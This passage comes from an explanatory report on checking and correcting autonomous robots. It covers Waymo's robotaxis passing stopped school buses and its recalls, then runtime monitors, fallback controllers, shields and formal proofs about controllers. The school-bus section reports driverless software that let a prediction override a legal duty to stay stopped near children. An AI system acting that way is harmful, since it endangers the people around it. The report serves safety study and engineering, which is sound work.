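Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo's total mileage is very close to that distance. In June, Waymo (2026) said its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it should have reached 275 million early in July, but it still hasn't passed the test.

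Waymo hasn't shown that its record is free of deaths. Its data hub groups deaths with serious injuries because the company considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes up to the end of 2024, but their study covers only the first 50 million miles. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, though the actual number could easily be one or five by chance.

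The test also assumes that the car doesn't change, but Waymo's figures combine every software release since its driverless service began. The company says it combines them because dividing the miles would make each result less certain, and because recent releases account for most of the miles anyway. The cars also drive in more places than they used to. In 2021 the driverless cars were only in Phoenix, and Atlanta still accounts for only 8.6 million miles. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the national death rate covers freeways and country roads that the comparison leaves out.

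None of this weakens the finding on injuries, because the gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers is too wide to be chance. But an average over many software releases is weak evidence about the release a car is running now, and one release in 2025 introduced a fault that no one could have detected from these figures.

### Driving past stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Every state requires drivers to stop and wait. A Waymo robotaxi that illegally passes the bus without hitting anyone adds to the company's mileage but not to its crashes, so it slightly lowers the company's crash rate.

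Atlanta's school district recorded its first case of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in May 2025 and had six by mid-November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The case that attracted attention happened on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the driverless car came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus, then steered around its front and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's investigators learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, the investigators thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

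News of the Atlanta incident led Austin's school district to review footage from its bus cameras. They had filmed Waymo vehicles illegally passing stopped school buses 19 times between 19 August and 14 November. A district police officer told FOX 7 Austin that none of the bus drivers had reported a problem (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that in early November, before the district's count became public, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the Atlanta incident an "edge case". However, stopped school buses are common in American cities on school days.

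Waymo's own engineers also noticed in October that its cars were passing buses more often, and traced a cause. On 30 October a company committee approved an urgent software change, which reached the whole fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November.

On 5 November, Waymo assured the Austin school district that updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five more violations had followed, including one while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. They demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

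Those five violations are weak evidence that the repair failed, because the last filmed case was on 14 November, when some cars had not yet received the update. Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December, which was more worrying because the district said it came after the company had finished the update.

### What the recall report explains

In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. It explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority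 vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

A feature for giving way to buses conflicted with the duty to stay stopped for them. The repair stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on.

The car wrongly predicted that it was in the way, and the software then let that prediction override a legal duty. With a strict ranking that put the duty first, the car would have stayed where it was despite the bad prediction. This is good evidence for fixing at least some priorities in advance. The law was clear and well known long before the first car reached Austin. Waymo doesn't explain in the report whether its software ranks its priorities explicitly or sets them in some other way, such as through weights.

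The case also shows why checking a set of priorities once isn't enough. The feature had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, and it became dangerous when engineers changed a different part of the program. Whatever tests Waymo ran on the August release didn't stop it from reaching the fleet.

The recalled fault can't explain every incident, because Atlanta's first case came three months before the August release. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, although the two districts had counted 25 violations by then.

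### The wrong answer on 12 January

Waymo reported "successful validation" of the repair before sending it out. In early December it also tested two of its cars for four hours in an Austin car park, with seven buses that the school district provided. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

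A short test like this can easily miss an occasional fault. A car that fails to stop for one bus in 200 has about a 61% chance of stopping for 100 in a row. A car park also lacks most of what might confuse the software on a street, such as several lanes of traffic moving past the bus.

One later violation had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus was picking up children on a five-lane street in Austin with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

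The Waymo car sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another human driver went past. A worker in Michigan then answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, followed by the driver behind it.

The software's first response was correct, and a person overruled it. A strict ranking would not have helped here, because a car that accepts the answer "No" would not apply the rule about school buses. Waymo could let remote staff keep a car stopped but not release it while its cameras may be detecting a bus's red lights. That would have worked in this case, but it would leave some cars stuck behind buses whose lights are off. Almost six weeks earlier, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what part its remote staff played around stopped school buses (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

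### Were the robotaxis better than human drivers?

Five human drivers broke the law at the same bus that morning. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, believed the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's cameras record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and they caught Waymo cars only 24 times between August and mid-January.

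But Waymo does very little of the driving in Austin. It covered about 20 million miles there between the start of 2025 and June 2026. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers in the urban area would have covered about 14 billion over the same period, excluding freeways. Waymo's share of the miles is roughly 0.15%, and a proportional share of the 7,000 violations a year would be about 10. This may be too low, because the school district covers only part of the urban area. But even if only half of the human miles were in the district, Waymo's proportional share would be about 20 violations a year, and its cars exceeded that in five months. This crude estimate suggests that in that period Waymo's cars passed stopped buses more often per mile than human drivers did, while causing far fewer injuries overall.

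A better comparison would use the number of stopped buses that each car met. NHTSA asked Waymo for that figure in December 2025.

### The recall query of November 2026

Violations continued into 2026. Atlanta's count had reached nine by January, according to Education Week (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall had fixed the defect. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator did so because "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy.

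That means the update didn't end the problem, either because it failed to fix the fault or because there were other causes, such as wrong answers from remote staff. But the update didn't necessarily make the cars worse. The period since the update is much longer than the period before, the fleet has been driving more, and people have been watching for violations.

Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". This is encouraging, and later changes may have worked even though the first did not. But the eight months include the summer holidays, and a citation usually requires a camera on the bus or a police officer nearby.

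Continual testing thus has a mixed record here. Waymo noticed the rise in violations within weeks, found one cause and updated every car in under two weeks, which nobody could do with human drivers. It was much less successful at confirming that the update had worked. Austin's count of violations depended on cameras that the district had installed to catch human drivers, and independent cameras will rarely be there to record a household robot breaking a rule in someone's kitchen.

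### Flooded roads and construction zones

Two more recalls followed in 2026. On 20 April an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers software going back to March 2022. Since the car had detected the water, the fault was in how the software responded. Waymo had not corrected it despite years of driving, probably because deep water on a fast road is rare.

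Waymo narrowed the operational design domain the same day, changing its maps and weather limits to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood while engineers worked on a permanent repair. Such a restriction can be made quickly and without fully understanding the fault, but it depends on predicting where the water will be. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

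The other recall also involved the software's priorities. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes such incidents to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company updated 3,871 vehicles in June to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

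On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another closed construction zone, near Burlingame, California. Nobody was hurt there. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The company stopped offering freeway rides everywhere else the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the state that its corrections work this time.

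## How can a robot be checked and corrected while it runs?

A runtime monitor is a program that compares a robot's behaviour with a specification as the robot moves, so that the robot can stop or change course within the same second. Waymo's recalls, by contrast, changed its cars' software weeks or months after the cars had broken a rule. A monitor checks only the run in progress, which is a far smaller job than proving every possible run safe, and it works even when nobody understands how the robot's neural networks reach their decisions.

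### Turning a rule into a number

Engineers often write rules for monitors in signal temporal logic, which combines conditions on measured quantities, such as distance or speed, with operators for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The rule "always stay 0.5 m from a person" becomes:

G (d ≥ 0.5)

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest person, and G (short for "globally") means "always". A longer rule might require the robot to slow to 0.3 m/s within two seconds whenever someone comes within a metre.

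The logic also provides a safety margin, which engineers call robustness. For a single reading, the margin is d − 0.5. For an "always" rule, it is the smallest margin so far, because one breach is enough to break the rule. Suppose a robot approaching a person measures the distance every 0.2 seconds:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Margin of this reading (m) | Margin of the "always" rule so far (m) |
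| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A monitor that checks only what has already happened raises the alarm at 0.6 seconds, when the robot is already too close. Triggering the alarm at a margin of 0.2 m instead of zero would help a slow robot, but a fast one still could not stop in time.

### Looking ahead

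A predictive monitor estimates the margin a short time ahead. The simplest kind assumes that everyone keeps moving at the same speed and in the same direction. After the first two readings, the gap is closing at 1.5 m/s, so the monitor predicts distances of 0.6 and 0.3 m for the next two. It can therefore raise the alarm at 0.2 seconds, which is 0.4 seconds before the breach.

Even that may be too late. Suppose the robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is:

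1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86 m

The robot travels 0.86 m before it stops, so if the alarm goes off at 0.9 m, it stops 4 cm from the person. To keep 0.5 m clear, it must start reacting at 1.36 m. It was already too late for that at the first reading, even though the margin was still 0.7 m. A useful prediction must cover at least the time the robot needs to stop, which is 0.95 seconds here.

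### Handing over to a trusted controller

An alarm helps only if the robot does something about it. In runtime assurance, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller that engineers trust. The best-known design, Simplex, works as follows:

1. An unproven controller, perhaps a neural network, drives the robot most of the time because it does the job well.
2. A monitor checks at fixed intervals whether the trusted controller could still keep the robot safe if it took over.
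3. If waiting until the next check might be too late, the monitor switches to the trusted controller. On a wheeled robot, this might do nothing but brake in a straight line.
4. When the robot is well inside the safe region again, the monitor hands control back.

Engineers have to verify the monitor and the trusted controller, but not the unproven controller. If the neural network commands full speed towards a wall, the robot still stops, as long as the monitor and the trusted controller work as assumed.

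The switching rule has to allow for the time between checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.15 m between checks, so the monitor should switch controllers as soon as it measures less than 1.36 + 0.15 = 1.51 m. It should hand control back only at a larger distance, such as 2 m. Otherwise the robot could switch back and forth between controllers at the boundary, as Winfield's robot dithered between two people.

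These distances assume that the person stands still. Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, add the farthest an obstacle could move while the robot brakes. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 1.43 m in the 0.95 seconds it needs to stop, so the distance grows from 1.36 m to 2.79 m. A robot that kept to this distance in a busy corridor would hardly move. Halving the robot's speed reduces the distance to 1.65 m, because the robot needs less room to stop and the person has less time to approach.

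A rule against all collisions needs rewording, because a person can always walk into a robot that has stopped. Aniculaesei and colleagues therefore require only "passive safety", which means the robot must not be moving when a collision happens. A stricter version also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid a collision.

Any such calculation assumes a top speed for the person, and that assumption can be wrong. Aniculaesei and colleagues verified a simulated delivery robot on the assumption that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 m/s, then added a monitor to check obstacle speeds. If the monitor detects something faster, the proof no longer applies and the robot brakes. This works if the robot detects the fast obstacle from far enough away, but a child who runs out of a nearby doorway may reach the robot almost as soon as it detects them.

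### A fallback that started too late

In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues applied the Simplex design to a surveillance drone. SOTER is a programming framework. A developer supplies an unproven controller, a trusted controller and a safety rule, and the software generates the switch between the two controllers. The drone had separate switches for its route planner, flight controller and battery.

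The rule for switching planners has to be cautious. For example, at each battery check, the monitor takes the drone's current charge and subtracts the most it could use in two check periods. If the remaining charge might not be enough to land from the drone's maximum height, a trusted planner takes over and lands the drone. The original planner gets control back only when the battery is more than 85% charged.

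The researchers deliberately put bugs in the route planner, so that some routes ran into obstacles, and simulated 104 hours of flight. The trusted controllers took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times, and the unproven controllers were still in charge more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash the monitor had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the trusted controller soon enough. If the 34 crashes are separate from the 109 rescues, about one emergency in four ended in a crash. The simulated city was fairly easy to fly in, with no wind and only stationary obstacles whose positions the drone already knew.

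The guarantee depended on every program running on schedule. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain that this is hard to ensure because too many tasks can overwhelm a processor, and because the time a task takes on modern hardware varies, with rare but very long delays. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels an extra 0.45 m if its trusted controller starts 0.3 seconds late, which uses up nearly all of a 0.5 m clearance. Xu and colleagues recommend working out how many missed deadlines a robot can tolerate, instead of assuming it will never miss one.

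Desai and colleagues believed that a real-time operating system, which runs urgent tasks on schedule, would prevent such crashes. Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, used one on a four-legged robot that learned to walk through real forests. The learning software ran on the graphics chip and issued commands 20 times a second, while the trusted controller ran on the main processor 200 times a second. The trusted controller took over if the robot came within 1.2 m of an obstacle or if its body rose or sank too far.

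In 20 runs the robot never fell or hit anything, and it reached its goal in 19. Three rival designs, which also had fallbacks, each fell six or seven times and collided two to four times in 20 runs. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better timing, because the designs also differed in other ways. With only 20 runs, the true rate of falls or collisions could still be as high as about 14%, by the same reasoning as for road miles.

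The forest robot also learned from the trusted controller's takeovers. It stored the controller's actions as training examples and lost reward for each takeover it caused. Each takeover therefore served as a test result, which the robot started using without waiting for a software release.

### Fighter jets

The system of this kind with the longest service record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It protects fighter pilots, so the unproven controller is a person. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of deaths in F-16s happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Hard turns can make pilots black out or lose their sense of direction. Auto GCAS takes over just before it is too late to avoid a crash and pulls the aircraft up.

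The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that one of those pilots was a trainee who had lost consciousness. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. The rescue counts leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any safe flights it interrupted.

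Air forces are still adding Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy plans to install it on two types of jet, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will fit it to its F-16s. Retrofitting is slow. Chin's *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* (2026) reports that 139 of Taiwan's upgraded older F-16s still lacked the system in January 2026, partly because digital software has to work with a fundamentally analogue design.

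Auto GCAS has some advantages that a care robot lacks. The ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and climbing is nearly always a safe response.

### Blocking a command or adjusting it

A shield blocks only the controller's unsafe actions and lets it choose among the rest, which is less drastic than replacing the whole controller over one bad command. Engineers use a model of the robot and its surroundings to work out which actions in each situation could make a safety breach unavoidable. If a care robot can turn left, turn right or go straight, and going straight would bring it too close to a resident, the shield removes that option.

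Shields suit robots with a short list of possible actions. A speed or a steering angle can take any value, so engineers often use a control barrier function, which alters a command as little as necessary. They define a margin h(x) that is zero or more when the robot's state x is safe. A command u is acceptable if:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes under that command, and α is a positive constant. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at the edge of the safe region, where h is zero, it may not shrink at all. The software then looks for the acceptable command closest to the one the controller proposed.

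For the 0.5 m rule, h is d − 0.5. If the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed v, h shrinks at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). Suppose α is 1 per second and the controller requests a speed of 1.5 m/s. The robot can travel at that speed until it is 2 m away. Its limit then falls to 0.7 m/s at 1.2 m, 0.4 m/s at 0.9 m and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m. At 0.4 m the limit is −0.1 m/s, so the robot has to back away. This robot slows down gradually, whereas a Simplex robot would keep going at full speed and then brake hard.

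If α is too high, the robot may have to brake harder than it can. With an α of 2, for example, it could keep moving at 1.5 m/s until it was 1.25 m away, but it would then have to brake at 3 m/s², and it can manage only 2 m/s². Engineers therefore have to build the robot's braking limits into the margin or choose a lower α. A shield has a similar weakness, because it can rule out only the dangers its model includes.

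### Monitoring for the Robot Operating System

Many robots run on a software platform called the Robot Operating System (ROS). Developers often assemble a robot from separate ROS packages, and two packages that each work correctly can be dangerous together. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) gives the example of a wheeled base with an arm. The navigation package doesn't check whether the arm is sticking out, and the arm's package doesn't check whether the base is moving.

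They extended ROSMonitoring, a tool that intercepts messages between packages, to enforce three rules on a simulated robot:

- It may start driving only when its arm is folded or in a carrying position.
- It may not start a new arm movement while driving.
- It may not open its gripper while driving.

In one test, the robot picked up a box and started a five-metre drive. After two metres, it received a command to open its gripper. It dropped the box without the monitor, but kept the gripper closed and drove on when the monitor was running. In the other test, the monitor blocked an arm movement in the same way.

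To block a command, the monitor must send a refusal to the program that requested it. If the monitor just discarded the request, the program would wait indefinitely for a reply. Once the robot has accepted a command, the monitor must cancel it instead, because hiding the progress reports would not stop the robot from moving.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando ran over 8 million very short actions to measure how much monitoring slows them down. Monitoring typically made the actions take 6.5 times as long. With one pair of programs exchanging commands, this came to about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action, which hardly matters for a ten-second drive but would matter for a trusted controller that issues a command every 5 milliseconds. This kind of monitor is therefore better suited to checking whole tasks than individual motor commands.

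The three rules also leave a gap. If the arm starts to unfold just before a request to drive arrives, it may still count as folded, so the monitor would accept both movements. The robot would then drive with its arm moving without breaking any rule.

### Monitors learned from data

Simple physics is enough to predict a braking distance, but a robot needs data to predict what another driver or a pedestrian will do. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor learned from simulated runs. In one example, a plane is coming in to land while vehicles cross the runway, and the monitor uses noisy observations of the vehicles to estimate the risk of a collision within a set number of steps.

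Rare events give a monitor little data to learn from. Suppose a truck drives onto the runway in 1 of 20 simulated landings. An ordinary model would put the chance at 5%. Skurka and colleagues' model instead keeps a range, perhaps 1% to 20%, and the monitor uses whichever values within its ranges give the highest risk. The ranges narrow as more data come in. The method also directs new simulations to the situations where the monitor's estimates are least certain.

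In a test with two mobile robots, the ordinary model underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while the new one almost always overestimated it. On a larger version of that test, the more conservative estimates took 20 milliseconds each instead of 1.8, which is still fast enough for many robots. But when the models had more than 10,000 states, none of the learned monitors came close to the correct risks, and a robot in a crowded kitchen would need a model larger than that.

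When a robot relies on cameras, its images don't directly supply the distance d that the rule needs. Engineers can add a program that finds people and estimates their distance, but that program can fail too. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares images instead. A pretrained neural network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes get similar lists. The engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and the monitor measures how far the current image's embedding is from the nearest reference embedding.

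In their example, the rule is that a gripper must always be empty, and the reference images show it empty. Over four frames, the distance to the nearest reference image is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and then 0.427. The threshold is 0.409, so the monitor reports a breach at the fourth frame, where the gripper is holding an object. Subtracting each distance from the threshold gives a safety margin, as with the 0.5 m rule.

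The choice of threshold trades missed events against false alarms. In a simple navigation test, a more cautious setting raised the share of true events that the monitor caught from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor agreed with the correct labels 94% of the time, compared with 57% for Qwen2-VL, a small and now dated model that answers questions about images. The monitor also got the order of events right in four of five recordings. This is accurate enough to track the progress of a task but not to protect someone's hand, because at ten frames a second, a 6% error rate means about 36 wrong frames a minute.

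### Alarms that stay reliable over a long run

The more often a monitor checks a robot, the more likely it is to raise at least one false alarm. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a run of 100 checks would have a 99.4% chance of at least one. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an alarm that keeps the chance of any false alarm during a run below a chosen limit, however long the run lasts.

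Their monitor tests a barrier certificate, a function B that gives each state a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a robot that starts with a score of 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of ever leaving the safe region. But when engineers learn B from data, the condition about the average may be false, or may become false later, for example when a motor wears out.

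The test works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with one imaginary coin and at each step can bet that B will rise. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 1 in 20. Setting the alarm to go off at 20 coins therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however long the robot runs. The simplest strategy bets everything at every step, so the number of coins changes in proportion to B. If B starts at 0.02, the alarm goes off when B reaches 0.4. Cao and colleagues' strategy bets more when B has been rising steadily and stops betting when B has been falling.

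One experiment tested a monitor on a learned policy for a robot arm that opened a drawer and moved a bowl and a bottle. The experiment introduced six faults, such as turning every movement command by 90° or pushing the hand with a constant force. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When the monitor's alarms were set to lock the arm's joints, that number fell to 19. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault.

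That result required a more sensitive setting, which raised the limit on false alarms from 10% of runs to about 27%. With the limit at 10%, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. In some of the runs the monitor missed, the arm left within 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

The guarantee applies to each run separately, so with a 5% limit, 1,000 runs under a valid certificate could still produce about 50 false alarms. An alarm shows only that the certificate no longer fits what is happening, which doesn't necessarily mean that danger is close. On one simulated system with an invalid certificate, 47% of runs raised an alarm but none left the safe region.

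### When the monitor is wrong too

A monitor that relies on the robot's own perception software can share its mistakes. If the software doesn't detect a person, d is the distance to someone else or has no value, and the margin wrongly appears safe. The Cruise robotaxi's fallback was wrong because its software had misjudged where the impact was, and a monitor using the same estimate would have approved it. Engineers can allow for small errors by increasing the switching distance, for example from 1.51 m to 1.71 m if the measured distance could be wrong by 0.2 m, but this doesn't help when the robot hasn't detected the person at all. A separate sensor that works differently, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper, gives better protection, although a bumper detects people only when it touches them.

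False alarms also cause harm, so Air Combat Command specifies that Auto GCAS should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. A jet that pulled up needlessly could endanger its pilot, and a car that brakes needlessly may be hit from behind. People who get frequent false alarms also learn to ignore the real ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a care robot's trips is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous trips but also stops 1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 trips it would stop 99 dangerous ones and 999 safe ones. Staff would find nothing wrong in about ten of every eleven stops, and might well switch the monitor off.

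A robot may have no safe action left. A humanoid can fall on someone if its power is cut, and so can a drone if its motors stop over a crowd. Even a wheeled robot with perfect sensors can be too close to stop in time. If someone steps out of a doorway 0.6 m in front of a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s, braking can't prevent a collision because the robot needs 0.86 m to stop. The robot has to slow down before it reaches the doorway, even though its monitor hasn't detected anyone yet. With the same brakes and reaction time, it would have to be travelling at 1.2 m/s or less to avoid touching the person, and at about 0.35 m/s or less to stay 0.5 m away.

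## Can a learned controller be proved safe?

Unlike a monitor, a proof can cover every possible run in advance. For example, an engineer might prove that a care robot always slows down before a doorway, whoever is behind it. The difficulty depends on what the proof is about. Engineers can prove useful things about a robot's decision logic (the program that chooses what to do next) and about small neural networks that turn sensor readings into commands. So far they can prove things about a whole robot moving among people only in simplified models.

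### Decision logic

Some robots make their high-level choices with a program called a rational agent, which stores what it currently takes to be true (its "beliefs"), what it is trying to achieve (its "goals"), and plans for acting on them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe how to check such a program by model checking, the exhaustive method that researchers also used on Care-O-bot. They check the program itself instead of a simplified description of it. A special version of the Java platform runs the program and, wherever it could continue in more than one way, goes back to try each one.

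The program's choices also depend on sensor reports, so the checker tries every combination of them. In one example, a robot searches a nine-square grid for a person buried in rubble. Each time the program requests sensor data, the checker tries both "person here" and "no person here". Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot never believes it has found a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square.

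This result is only about the robot's beliefs. To prove that the robot will actually find the person, they had to add three assumptions:

- The sensors report a person exactly when the robot is in the same square.
- The robot is always in the square it believes it is in.
- The person stays still.

The proof fails if the person can move, because they might crawl into a square the robot has already searched. The advantage of this method is that anyone can read and dispute the assumptions.

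Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied the method to a platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle driven by a professional. A vehicle joining in the middle sends a request to the leader, which instructs another vehicle to open a gap of about 17 metres and then sends its agreement to the joining vehicle. The researchers verified that a vehicle never starts changing lanes to join unless it has recorded receiving the leader's agreement. The check took about 12 hours.

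The check took so long because the number of combinations of beliefs and messages grows very quickly. When the researchers tried to add procedures for delayed messages, the checker could no longer verify anything, so they left those procedures out. This is a serious gap because a platoon depends on radio messages, and a vehicle could act on an outdated agreement. To check timing, they used a different tool on a simpler model of the leader and three followers. It confirmed in less than three seconds, for example, that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

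The platoon leader's agreement doesn't guarantee that the space is clear. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) therefore adds reasoning about space. Each vehicle has a "reservation", the space it needs to drive safely, and can make a "claim" on space in another lane. It turns the claim into a reservation only after deciding that the move is safe, and that decision still depends on its sensors.

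Model checking also works on ranked rules. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a check of software like that in Winfield's robot, which kept others out of a hole. A proof can cover only the priorities that the rule language can express. The language in this paper could rank people's safety above the robot's, but it couldn't express exceptions, such as letting the robot move slightly too close to someone to avoid being destroyed.

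### Proving something about a network

A neural network has no beliefs or plans to inspect, only arithmetic. Many networks consist of units that calculate max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Here is a network with two such units:

y = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x)

Suppose the input x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the specification requires the output y to stay below 0.8.

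The quickest method follows the range of possible values through the network. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5. The other unit's output has the same range, so their sum lies between 0 and 1. Because 1 is more than 0.8, this method can't prove that the network meets its specification. The bound is too loose because it allows both units to reach 0.5 at once, which never happens.

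Splitting the problem into cases gives a better answer. If x is 0.5 or less, the first unit outputs zero and y = 0.5 − x, which is at most 0.5. If x is 0.5 or more, the other unit outputs zero and y = x − 0.5, which is also at most 0.5. So y never exceeds 0.5, and the network meets its specification. If the specification had required y to stay below 0.4, splitting would have produced the counterexample x = 0, where y = 0.5.

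However, each extra unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. The best tools therefore combine the two methods. They calculate bounds first, split on one unit if the bounds are too loose, and then calculate tighter bounds for each half.

### ACAS Xu

The best-known early success in verifying learned controllers involved prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was inconveniently large for aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 units and takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. It either advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Engineers had tested earlier versions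 of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested ten properties with a new verification tool. One was that the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The tool proved this for all 42 networks tested, in about eight hours altogether. It often had to split on only about a tenth of the units before the bounds determined the rest.

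The tool showed that one property held for 41 networks, but it ran out of time on the other four. Another check found an input for which a network gave inconsistent advice, and the researchers said they would correct the fault by retraining.

The tool also found that 35 networks could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. The researchers later decided this was acceptable and set aside the specification, because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

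These proofs covered only the advice, and Katz and colleagues left for later the question of whether an aircraft that follows it avoids a collision. Their tool also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so a rounding error could in principle have produced a false proof.

### What current tools can handle

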